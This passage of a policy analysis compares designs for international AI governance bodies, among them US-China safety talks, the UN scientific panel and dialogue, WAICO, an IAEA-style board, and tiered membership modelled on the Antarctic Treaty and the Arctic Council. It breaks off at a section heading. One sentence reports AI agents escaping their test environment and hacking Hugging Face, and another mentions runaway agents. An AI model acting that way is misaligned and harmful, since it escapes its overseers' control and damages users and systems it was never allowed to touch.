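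By late November, the talks covered more subjects than in September, but the public commitments were no more precise. Guo Shan, an analyst at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of real safety talks had probably narrowed. A scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China had exposed a fight inside the US government, and Guo said Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". Western institutes have the same difficulty with CnAISDA.

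### Leakage, and the case for limited subjects

The risk of leaks, already an argument for keeping a group small, is greater when a member is a rival. A developer can use a set of hacking tasks to train a model as well as to measure its skill. Pre-release test results would show a competitor how good a company's next product is. Trump gave the commercial version of this objection in September: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

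The usual reply is to keep the subjects narrow. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts in the two governments, but not a negotiation in which each side gives something up. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes that the two governments could agree on red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft, but the paper regards this more ambitious proposal as out of reach for now. The incident channel is a modest step of the kind Brookings favours. A warning about a runaway agent might need to include only what the agent is doing and which computers it is using, not how it was built.

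This deals with much of the leakage problem, but it gives up the reason for inclusion, which was that both leading producers must accept limits. In the earlier example, the total risk fell to 2 per cent because each producer cut its own chance of causing a disaster. A warning channel may reduce the damage once something has gone wrong, but it leaves each producer as free as before to build what it likes.

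Another reply is to send scientists instead of officials, as happened to some extent in San Francisco. Elmgren and Guest thought that experts from CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory could give foreign institutes relatively authoritative information about Chinese tests for biological weapons risks, even without a national institute. Such experts can compare methods without committing their governments to anything. But they are not fully independent. DigiChina notes that all of CnAISDA's member institutions are subject to state supervision, so a government worried about leaks to the Chinese state has reason to worry about visiting academics too.

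### Delay

A rival could also use its seat to slow everyone else down. In a body that works by consensus, it could block a standard or ask for more study while its own companies kept building. Talks outside any formal body can also cause delay if one side holds back its own measures to avoid offending the other. Trump did this in November when he put off tougher chip limits, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

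Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposed judging the September summit partly by whether China made measurable progress on its earlier commitments. He also warned against giving up lasting American advantages. The test is sensible but hard to apply to AI, because the commitments so far contain little that anyone could measure. There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. Before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

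Delay is less of a danger in work that does not require members to agree. A government can send an alert without a vote, and two laboratories can compare test methods without waiting for a common text. A government could therefore include a rival in this kind of work and exclude it from a body that writes standards by consensus. If it later wanted the rival to be bound by those standards, it would have to let the rival help write them, since a power such as China is unlikely to accept rules that it had no part in writing.

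### A settlement between two powers

Other governments could object to a deal between the United States and China because they had no part in making it, as they could with any small group's rules. This concern has some basis, since Wang Yi proposed in a speech in October that the two countries discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards".

China's official position is that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry repeated this on 28 September, when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for the world. The spokesman was also asked that day whether the dialogue followed the American preference for a narrow focus on safety and warnings. He again pointed to the UN and did not answer directly, according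 to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* ("Does the AI mechanism lean towards the American approach?"). China had also just founded WAICO, so it was not relying entirely on a deal with Washington.

Supporters of starting with two powers say that others can join later. That seems realistic for the incident channel. Chinese firms have used American chips in third countries, and the November export rule names Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A dangerous agent could run on computers in any of these countries, and that country's government would then need a warning as much as Beijing would. Adding these governments would take little away from the first two members.

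An agreement limiting what companies may build would be harder to open to new members. The two powers would already have settled the difficult trade-offs, and each newcomer would have to accept their bargain or ask to reopen it. The two powers also disagree about whether there should be a wider body, since China wants a UN process and Trump rejects "globalist regulation".

### What would show that inclusion changes a rival's conduct?

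The best evidence for inclusion would be an act that put China at a disadvantage and that it would probably not have taken as an outsider. For example, it might use the incident channel to report a dangerous failure in a Chinese system before foreign experts had found it. Or its regulators might adopt a test worked out with the Americans, and a Chinese developer might delay a model because of the result. The evidence would be stronger if such acts continued after relations had worsened. Silence on the channel during a serious incident that both governments knew about would count against inclusion. The same tests apply to the United States, which is the rival from China's point of view.

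The agreement on military AI does not yet meet this standard. It may only record what both armed forces already intended to do, and no one has announced a way to check it.

The history of CnAISDA is better evidence, but it is ambiguous. Singer and colleagues argue that the presence of Chinese experts at Bletchley and in other international discussions helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, and that CnAISDA grew out of this. They found, however, that as of June 2025 this institutional change had not led to substantive domestic safety policy, in particular rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models. China also had domestic reasons to act. The Communist Party's leadership had already called for systems to oversee AI safety in July 2024.

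It is also unclear whether inclusion led China to create the association. China did so three months after the Network met without China, so a wish to end its exclusion may have mattered as much as its earlier welcome at Bletchley. Zhipu's signature in Seoul allows a cleaner comparison. Researchers could check whether Zhipu has since tested its models more thoroughly, or held any back, compared with Chinese developers that made no such promise. They would have to consider whether Zhipu signed because it was already more careful than the others.

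## The case for universal membership

Supporters of universal membership argue that every country whose people bear the risks of frontier AI should have a seat wherever governments make rules for it. If a criminal uses an American model to shut down a hospital's computers in Lagos, the patients suffer, but their government had no say in how the developer tested the model or when it released it. Nigeria cannot regulate a company in California, and nothing obliges the US government to weigh the interests of Nigerian patients.

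The argument for universal membership relies on what political philosophers call the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This principle supports a seat for every state only if decisions about frontier AI in one country affect people in others, and if a government's seat gives its people a say.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argue that individual countries struggle to constrain AI through regulation but cannot avoid its effects. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the 11,079 incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded between July 2023 and June 2024, but only 322 of these, about 3 per cent, affected several EU member states. The count also covers cyberattacks in general, many of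 which may have had nothing to do with AI. An incident in July 2026 supports the argument better. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Developers worldwide store and download models there, so a failed test at one American company could have harmed users in dozens of countries.

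The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody knows before a decision whom it will affect. The principle that everyone affected should have a say must therefore cover everyone the decision might affect, which would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. For most policies, that seems a reason to reject the principle. The objection is weaker for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control, because these could reach everyone. The case for universal membership is therefore strongest for the gravest risks and weak for matters each country can settle for itself, such as rules on chatbots for children.

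The principle also doesn't lead directly to equal votes. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. If the stakes are lives, India should have far more votes than Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people. One vote per state follows instead from the equality of sovereign states.

Seats go to governments, so people in one-party states such as Cuba and Laos gain a say only to the extent that their governments speak for them. Universalists can answer that no better channel exists, and that leaving a country out gives its people no say at all.

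### How many states were outside

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The body examined seven initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 AI principles, a G7 ministerial statement, a GPAI declaration, the drafting of the Council of Europe convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in none of them, and that only the seven G7 members had taken part in all of them.

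The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. Most states cannot join the G7 or the G20, so any sample that includes them will show many non-participants. The advisory body also left out UN texts. UNESCO's member states, which include nearly every country, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. If the advisory body had counted it, almost every state would have taken part in at least one initiative. The figure of 118 is better evidence that a small group of governments was writing most of the new texts than that the other states had no forum.

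The count is also out of date, because it predates the UN's Global Dialogue and WAICO. Most of the states that later signed WAICO's agreement had taken part in none of the seven initiatives. Since July 2026 every UN member has had a place in at least one forum on governing AI, so no UN member would be left out of a new count that included the Dialogue. It is now more useful to measure what a state can do with its place than whether it has one.

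### The UN version

The UN gives every state a voice through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and leaves the science to a small group of experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created both in resolution 79/325, of 26 August 2025, and limited them to non-military AI.

The Panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General invites applications under published criteria and proposes 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them. He must balance regions and sexes, consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and take account of the names governments put forward. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and UN staff cannot serve. No more than two experts may share a nationality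 or an employer.

Under that last rule, the United States and China can have at most four of the 40 experts between them, although most of the leading developers are based there. But at least 153 member states still have no national on the Panel, if each expert counts for one country. Even a universal organisation has to leave most states out of writing the first draft. The Assembly partly made up for this by requiring one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

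The UN General Assembly overwhelmingly approved the list of panel members on 12 February 2026, despite a strong objection from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Under consensus, that objection could have stopped the appointments. Majority voting allowed the states affected by frontier AI to proceed without the agreement of the United States, which builds most of it.

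But they could not make that country cooperate. The resolution does not oblige companies or governments to give the Panel information. The Panel summarises existing research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but prescribes nothing, so it cannot include test results that a developer keeps secret. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 Secretary-General Guterres urged outside experts, including those at frontier developers and AI safety institutes, to engage with the Panel.

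The Panel published its first findings in July 2026. The summary of its *Предварительный доклад* ("Preliminary Report", 2026) promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and describes the potential benefits of AI as enormous. By 21 September the Panel was more alarmed, warning that existing safeguards were "unravelling" and calling for new ones. With only 40 scientists, it was able to issue this warning between annual reports. The 193 governments would probably have taken much longer to issue a statement.

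Every government can speak at the Global Dialogue, and companies, researchers and campaigners can also take part. It meets once a year for one or two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside a larger UN event. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. The subjects include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models, and the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries.

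UN meetings usually run for about six hours a day, so a two-day meeting has about 12 hours. Five-minute speeches from all 193 member governments would take about 16 hours. Even if half the governments stayed silent, prepared statements would take up most of the meeting.

The Assembly had also decided that the Geneva session would produce a summary of what participants said, written by the two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. Governments do not negotiate this text or vote on it, so it can record disagreement, but no government has to accept anything in it.

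The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, could go a little further, because its co-chairs must consult governments to find a common understanding of the priorities for international governance. The result will feed into a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly can then consider giving the Panel and the Dialogue broader tasks. Until then, universalists who want the UN to set limits on frontier AI have only scheduled discussions about whether it should.

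Money also affects who can use a seat. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources, and encouraged states, foundations and private companies to fund travel for participants from developing countries. The UN will publish these contributions, but a poor country's delegation may still depend on a donor, possibly a technology company, to get to Geneva.

### WAICO and sovereign equality

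China's version of universal membership places more weight on the equality of sovereign states. In this version, a government should be able to join without sharing the members' political values or giving them the right to change how it governs itself.

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, along with a 13-point action plan. Xi promoted it to other leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

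Some governments had little time to debate the agreement publicly. Kazakhstan invited comments on it until 15 July 2026, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). The signing took place in Shanghai the next day.

Twenty-nine states signed. They included China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia, according to 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, and by November it was 38. Of the first 37, 15 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and four in Europe, counting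 Russia and Georgia as European. None of the 37 belongs to the OECD.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Beijing Daily (2026) reported. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called all 38 states founding members and invited more to join, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed the order accepting the agreement, and Vesti.ru reported on 18 November that the Russian foreign ministry would have to notify China. The notice goes to China because it is the depositary, the government that keeps the official record of who has joined.

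The agreement's rules are less universal than the organisation's name implies. Georgia and Vietnam could simply sign in July, but countries that join later need the Council's approval. A country that applies in five years may have to persuade a Council of more than 38 governments, some of which may be its rivals.

WAICO's aims concern access as much as safety. Its founders want to widen access to AI technology and services and to promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Zakon.kz reports that the organisation also aims for common approaches to governance and standards, and that it will deal only with civilian AI. Guo said that the work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. A government may therefore join because it fears harm from a foreign model,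 or because it fears that its own hospitals and companies will never get a good one. The second fear is probably more pressing for many of WAICO's signatories, and a safety body made up of rich countries has little to offer them in addressing it.

Sovereign equality and the all-affected principle both support a seat for every state, and Guterres combined them in Shanghai. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But the principles differ on whether a state should have a say in what another state's companies do. Suppose a Chinese developer plans to release a model that could help amateurs make a dangerous virus, and Kenya wants it to wait. On the all-affected principle, Kenya has a claim to influence the decision because its people could die. On a strict view of sovereignty, China decides what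 Chinese companies may release, and Kenya can only ask. Sovereignty therefore protects the states that build frontier AI at least as much as those that do not.

A defender of WAICO could rightly reply that states often give up some freedom by treaty, and that consenting to one is an exercise of sovereignty. China could also lose a vote in the Council, where two-thirds of members can overrule the rest. Kenya's protection would then depend on whether Council decisions bind members on safety matters, which the known terms do not specify.

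### How unusual is WAICO's position?

Guey and colleagues tried to measure how WAICO differs from other bodies by scoring fifteen cases. They scored breadth of membership from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. They also scored the weight each founding text gives to each of several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. They calculated a body's orientation by adding its scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its scores for rights and safety. They scored emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries from 0 to 2.

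| Body or text | Breadth | Orientation | Emphasis on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 2 |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2 |
| African Union AI strategy | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 |
| OECD AI principles | 0.50 | −1.0 | 0 |
| The Network | 0.25 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Council of Europe convention | 0.40 | −1.5 | 0 |

On these scores, the UN and WAICO are equally open and give equal weight to development, but the UN gives much more weight to rights and safety. Two other cases, UNESCO's recommendation (+1.0) and China's 2023 initiative (+1.5), combine open membership with a score on the side of sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues count only the Chinese initiative as WAICO's neighbour, because they regard UNESCO as based on human rights. They conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation in this position.

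The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text with full marks on all five would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty. Guey and colleagues admit that they chose the two scales in advance and have not yet formally checked whether other coders would give the same scores. They also compared an early statement about WAICO with finished legal texts such as the Council of Europe convention, and early statements tend to include something for everyone.

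Another difficulty is that Guey and colleagues left out bodies such as the ITU, which is open to all states and has worked for decades to spread communications technology to poorer countries. They reply that the ITU is a technical agency, not a general organisation for governing AI, and that it does not put sovereignty first. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim that WAICO is new. WAICO is new as a general AI organisation with this mix of features, but much of its proposed work resembles what the ITU already does.

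In June 2026, Guey and colleagues made three predictions about WAICO, all of which now look correct. They expected its members to be mainly developing countries, which they are. They expected no political test for membership, and the agreement has no published admission criteria. They also expected little overlap with GPAI, and of the first 37 signatories, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia were also in GPAI. These results are weaker support than they seem, because Guey and colleagues based some of their predictions on reports about which regions China had invited, and the signing was only a month away. A harder test would be whether WAICO's Council keeps admitting states whose politics its leading members dislike.

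### The leaders' call of September 2026

A third group of governments wants the UN to do more about AI safety. On 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual high-level week in New York, they issued a call for control of frontier AI models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated the call.

They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and develop shared ways of reporting serious incidents. Governments should also ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This would help governments that have a seat but cannot assess a model themselves, and so have to rely on the judgment of others.

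Their most ambitious request was that the UN's members build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems crossed agreed capability thresholds. For example, if a model became able to break into well-defended networks without human help, the institution would call a meeting whether or not the developer's government wanted one. Under resolution 79/325, by contrast, the Dialogue meets once a year, so a dangerous model that appeared in August might not be discussed there until the next summer.

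The Straits Times lists 20 countries and the EU as signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries and the European Commission. The call remained open for endorsement, so one country may have joined between the two counts, but neither article explains the difference.

The call's signatories come from across the existing groups. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network, and Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed WAICO's agreement. Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates also signed the call, so support for stronger oversight extends beyond Western democracies. But Singapore was the only signatory from East or South-East Asia.

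Stanciuc names the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among those that did not sign. This weakens the call considerably, because verification requires examining developers' systems, and the most important developers are in countries whose leaders did not sign. Most of the signatories would be affected by frontier AI but have little of it to inspect, so they were asking other governments to accept inspections.

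Britain was absent, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. Negotiating through the G20 would include the United States, China and India from the start but leave out most of the 118 states in the UN's count. The leaders behind the call instead started with the wider membership and left the largest producers to join later.

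### A small board for a large membership

The most common objection to universal membership is that 193 governments cannot make difficult decisions in time. A developer may release a new model every few months, while a single dissatisfied state can delay a consensus text for years. Supporters of universal membership can accept this and still include every state by having all the members elect a small board to take most of the decisions.

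Supporters of universal membership usually point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by it. The IAEA has about 180 members, which all meet once a year in its General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors runs most of its business.

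Under the IAEA's 1956 statute, states can join the Board in two ways. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials. It then adds the most advanced member from each of eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats, mostly with the same states every year. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, under a formula that guarantees seats to each region, including five for Latin America and four each for Africa and Western Europe. Members cannot serve two elected terms in a row.

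Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 24. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, not counting abstentions, although the budget needs two-thirds. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations to the agency by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia both voted against, and either could have blocked the finding if the Board had worked by consensus.

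For AI, this design would guarantee the leading producers a place on the Board while leaving them unable to stop a decision alone. It would also give other regions a majority of the seats. But a state without a designated seat would rarely be on the Board. If about 167 states rotated through 22 seats in two-year terms, each would serve roughly once every 15 years. Between terms, a state would have a vote in the annual conference and whatever influence it had over its region's representatives, but it would probably not be on the Board when a model that threatened it came up for decision.

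Choosing the "most advanced" states in AI would be harder than it was for nuclear technology in 1956. A ranking based on frontier developers would start with the United States and China. One based on chipmaking would move the Netherlands and South Korea up and put Taiwan, which is not a UN member, near the top. Annual designation would let the list follow the technology, but the IAEA's outgoing Board makes the choice, and its members may not want to replace one of themselves with a newcomer. Changing the size of the Board is harder still. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge it to 43 seats, but by 2025 too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

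An AI agency would differ from the IAEA most in whom it inspects. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to, and each has volunteered only some of its civilian sites. They could accept a Board without a veto partly because its inspectors would mostly inspect other countries. An AI agency's inspectors would have to begin in the United States and China, where the most capable systems are. Accepting one vote each on a board of 35 would therefore be a far larger concession for those two governments than it was for the nuclear powers.

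## The case for tiers of membership and observer states

An elected board such as the IAEA's limits how many states decide at one time by making most members take turns. A body can get a similar result by giving some states votes and the rest associate or observer status. Supporters hope this will satisfy all the other camps. Experts could settle a testing method among themselves, a rival power could take part without gaining a veto, and a country without an institute would have somewhere to raise its concerns.

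Tiers of membership work only if a body can separate the rights that usually come with a seat. Suppose 50 governments want to join a body that tests frontier AI. If all 50 are full members and decide by consensus, any one of them can block a decision, and a secret method can leak from any of them. If only eight vote and see the secret methods, only those eight can block a decision or be the source of a leak, and the other 42 can still send staff and report incidents. But the 42 may lose interest in a body where they have no vote, and the eight may never let any of them become full members.

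### Three tiers for the Network

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed three classes of member for the Network just before its first meeting. They describe the Network at that time as more of a gathering than an organisation.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in everything, lead groups, help to run the Network |
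| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some resources, watch decisions being made | Contribute to groups, share information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join particular groups or projects, use some resources | Give expert advice, help with public engagement |

Adan and colleagues point out that many bodies already have tiers, including the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the standards organisation ISO. In their plan, core members would need strong computer security because they would see everything the Network shares.

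If the entry test had been applied strictly, two founders, Kenya and Australia, would probably have been associates, because neither had an institute. Governments rarely give up a vote they already have, so tiers are much easier to create before any government has a seat.

Adan and colleagues would also use the associate tier for countries that do serious work on AI safety but that core members do not want to work with closely, because of weak computer security or geopolitics. China is their main example. A country new to AI safety can earn a vote by building an institute, but China could remain an associate however good its institute was, because other governments object to working closely with it for other reasons. The launch of CnAISDA in February 2025 gave China an argument for core membership, at least on paper.

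If the members did not want the Chinese government even as an associate, they could admit particular Chinese institutions or experts as observers. Adan and colleagues suggest a governance institute at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, CAICT, and individuals such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. These observers could begin in working groups with a fixed end date, which would limit how long any problems lasted if the cooperation went badly.

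AI companies would be observers too. They could help develop standard testing methods, for example, but would probably have no place in a group that decided the Network's priorities. The Network could admit only companies that kept the voluntary safety commitments made at the White House and in Seoul, which would give companies a reason to keep them. Adan and colleagues advise against asking companies to share unreleased models with the whole Network. Companies probably give the American and British institutes such access partly because those governments have power over them that the Network lacks.

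Even the core members would not be equal. The most developed institutes, probably those of the UK and the United States, would have permanent places in the secretariat, and one to three others would rotate through the rest. Adan and colleagues also think that institutes might do best to share methods for testing national-security risks only with those that already exchange intelligence with them. A core member could therefore have a vote but never see how the United States tests whether a model can help make a nerve agent. This seems realistic, and it undermines one reason for refusing votes to other countries, because a country could vote without having access to the core members' secrets.

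### Two tracks for the summits

The AI summits have had informal tiers from the start. At Bletchley Park in 2023, all the governments present endorsed a declaration on the first day, and on the second day a smaller group of leaders agreed a further statement on safety testing. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), Velasco, Martinet and colleagues proposed making such a division permanent. They wrote before the Paris summit of February 2025, where more than 90 countries were expected.

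In their plan, Track 1 would cover the governance of the most advanced AI, and Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public interest. Track 1 countries would choose each summit's host from among themselves two years in advance, and a committee of these countries would set the Track 1 agenda. The host would set the Track 2 agenda and could invite many more countries to that track.

Velasco and colleagues suggest four criteria for Track 1: a country's AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of expert talent, and existing or planned regulation. The participants would review the criteria periodically, so that a country could qualify later. But the plan has no thresholds or review date, and a country might need to meet only one criterion. Almost any government drafting an AI law could claim to qualify, so the existing participants would in effect decide who qualifies.

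They suggest 16 participants for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the United States. China is in the top group here because the criteria concern what a country can do, while Adan and colleagues' plan also considers whether the other members trust it. The EU and five of its members take six places, but no African or Latin American country is on the list. If the EU's seat represents all 27 of its members, 156 UN member states would have no representative in Track 1.

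Velasco and colleagues propose that leading AI companies attend as observers if only governments can be members, arguing that the people who build the technology need to be present. But the plan would give Google DeepMind, which employed two of the 30 co-authors, a place in discussions closed to the governments of Nigeria and Brazil.

The lower tier is also weaker in the summit plan than in the plan for the Network. An associate of the Network would work on the same tests as the core members. Under the summit plan, a government that feared an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals would be in Track 2, discussing the benefits of AI, while Track 1 countries discussed that risk.

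### Earning a vote in Antarctica

Neither plan sets out a procedure for moving up. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has had one for decades. Any UN member state can join the treaty, but only *consultative parties* take part in decisions. Of the 58 parties, 29 are consultative, according to *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026). Twelve of these signed the original treaty and had the status automatically. The other 17 joined later and earned promotion from the existing members.

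An applicant must show that it does substantial scientific research in Antarctica, be bound by the treaty's environmental protocol, and be accepted by consensus of the existing consultative parties. It is easy to check whether a state has joined the protocol, but harder to judge whether its research is "substantial". The treaty gives two examples, setting up a research station and sending an expedition. Ferrada finds that the parties now also look for a stable national programme, published results, ships and other logistics, and cooperation with other countries. A testing body that required a "substantial" institute would face the same arguments about what counts.

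The consensus requirement has recently stopped all promotions. Belarus first applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. The parties considered both again, along with Turkey, at the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima and accepted none of them. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) encourages all three to keep trying. The next meeting is in South Korea in May 2027.

The stated reasons are mostly scientific. Russia questioned whether Canada does enough research, since it has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure or fully developed national programme. Other governments said that Belarus's results were hard to find and that it cooperated with few countries besides Russia. But Belarus has supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine is a consultative party. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*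 (2026) describes Ukraine as blocking Belarus, and China and Russia as blocking Canada. Diplomatic Courier treats the scientific reasons as little more than excuses.

Ferrada, who is more careful, thinks that the differences between the applicants mattered but that politics decided how much. He also says the applications became linked because opposition to one applicant made opposition to another more likely. Japan asked the parties to judge each case separately, while India argued that they should promote all the applicants or none, according to The Odessa Journal. Canada could do more research next year, but it has no control over Belarus's application.

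Consensus also makes each promotion harder than the last, because every new consultative party can block the next applicant. Suppose each party has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a given applicant, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them accept is 78 per cent with 12 parties but only 56 per cent with 29. Governments do not decide independently, so these figures are only an illustration. An AI body that promoted associates by consensus would run the same risk of blocked promotions. For example, one member could hold up Brazil's application until the others agreed to promote that member's ally.

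Parties without a vote also seem to take less interest. All 29 consultative parties attended the Hiroshima meeting, but only 15 of the 29 non-voting parties did. Some of the absentees may do little in Antarctica or lack the money to send a delegation. Even so, a tiered AI body should not assume that all its lower-tier members will attend.

### Permanent observers in the Arctic

In the Arctic Council, observers cannot become members. Its eight members are the states with territory in the Arctic, and they decide everything by consensus. Six organisations of Indigenous peoples, the *permanent participants*, take a full part in discussions but cannot block a decision. By 2024 the Council had 38 observers, including 13 states. According to the Council's 2013 manual, their primary role is to observe. They can also contribute to working groups, which do most of the Council's practical work, but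 any member can object to an observer's project or presence.

The Arctic Council's members took years to agree on which states to admit as observers. They put off applications in 2009 and again in 2011, when they adopted criteria for admission. *Non-Arctic States*, an article in the 2012 Arctic Yearbook, reports that an applicant had to, among other things, recognise the Arctic states' sovereignty and jurisdiction, respect the values and traditions of Arctic peoples, and show that it was willing and able to pay for some of the work. In 2013 the Council admitted China, India, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

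Most of these criteria test whether an applicant accepts the members' authority, and only the last concerns what it can contribute. An AI body could similarly require observers to accept that each state regulates its own developers. That would reassure the United States and China. But some governments would want observer status to argue for a say in what foreign developers release, and they would have to give up that argument to be admitted.

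Formal status made less difference to attendance at the Arctic Council than the long dispute over observer status might suggest. *Actor participation in the Arctic Council, 1998–2025* (Ivanova, 2026) compiles records of 171 meetings. China had been attending meetings of senior officials since November 2007 and Japan since November 2009, years before they became observers. The EU never became an observer, but the Council let it attend most meetings on an ad hoc basis. The members decide who attends in either case, but official observers normally receive an invitation, while others can't count on one.

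Arctic Council observers have mostly helped with the members' projects. In 2013, for example, Singapore asked to attend a working group to share what it had learned from an oil spill, and the group agreed. Observers also supply data on shipping and pollution. But Polar Connection's *Trends Among the Arctic Council Observers, 2015-2017* found their participation in working groups inconsistent and "sometimes even erratic". The only observer then leading a project was a finance corporation with close ties to the Nordic members. By 2020, three observer states (Poland, South Korea and the UK) had reported leading or sponsoring projects.

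This record should reassure members who fear that observers will take over, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants outsiders to influence decisions. Observers may agree with the members' priorities, or they may keep quiet because a single member could exclude them. Ivanova's data cannot show which explanation is right, because they cover attendance but not what anyone achieved.

Observers can also lose access through no fault of their own. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the other seven members of the Arctic Council suspended their work in it. Over the Circle's *And Then There Were Seven* (2022) noted that this also affected the 13 observer governments, because their role centred on the working groups. Estonia and Latvia, which hoped to become observers in 2023, did not know how the Council would handle their applications. The working groups resumed regular meetings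 only in 2024, and only online, according to the Belfer Center's *Arctic Governance, Geopolitics, and Security*. Observers could then rejoin some of their work.

A tiered AI body would face the same danger if its members included rival powers. It could protect associates and observers by giving them some rights that do not depend on meetings. For example, the secretariat could have a standing duty to send every participant warnings about dangerous models, even when the members refuse to meet.

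### What observers won in the Council of Europe convention

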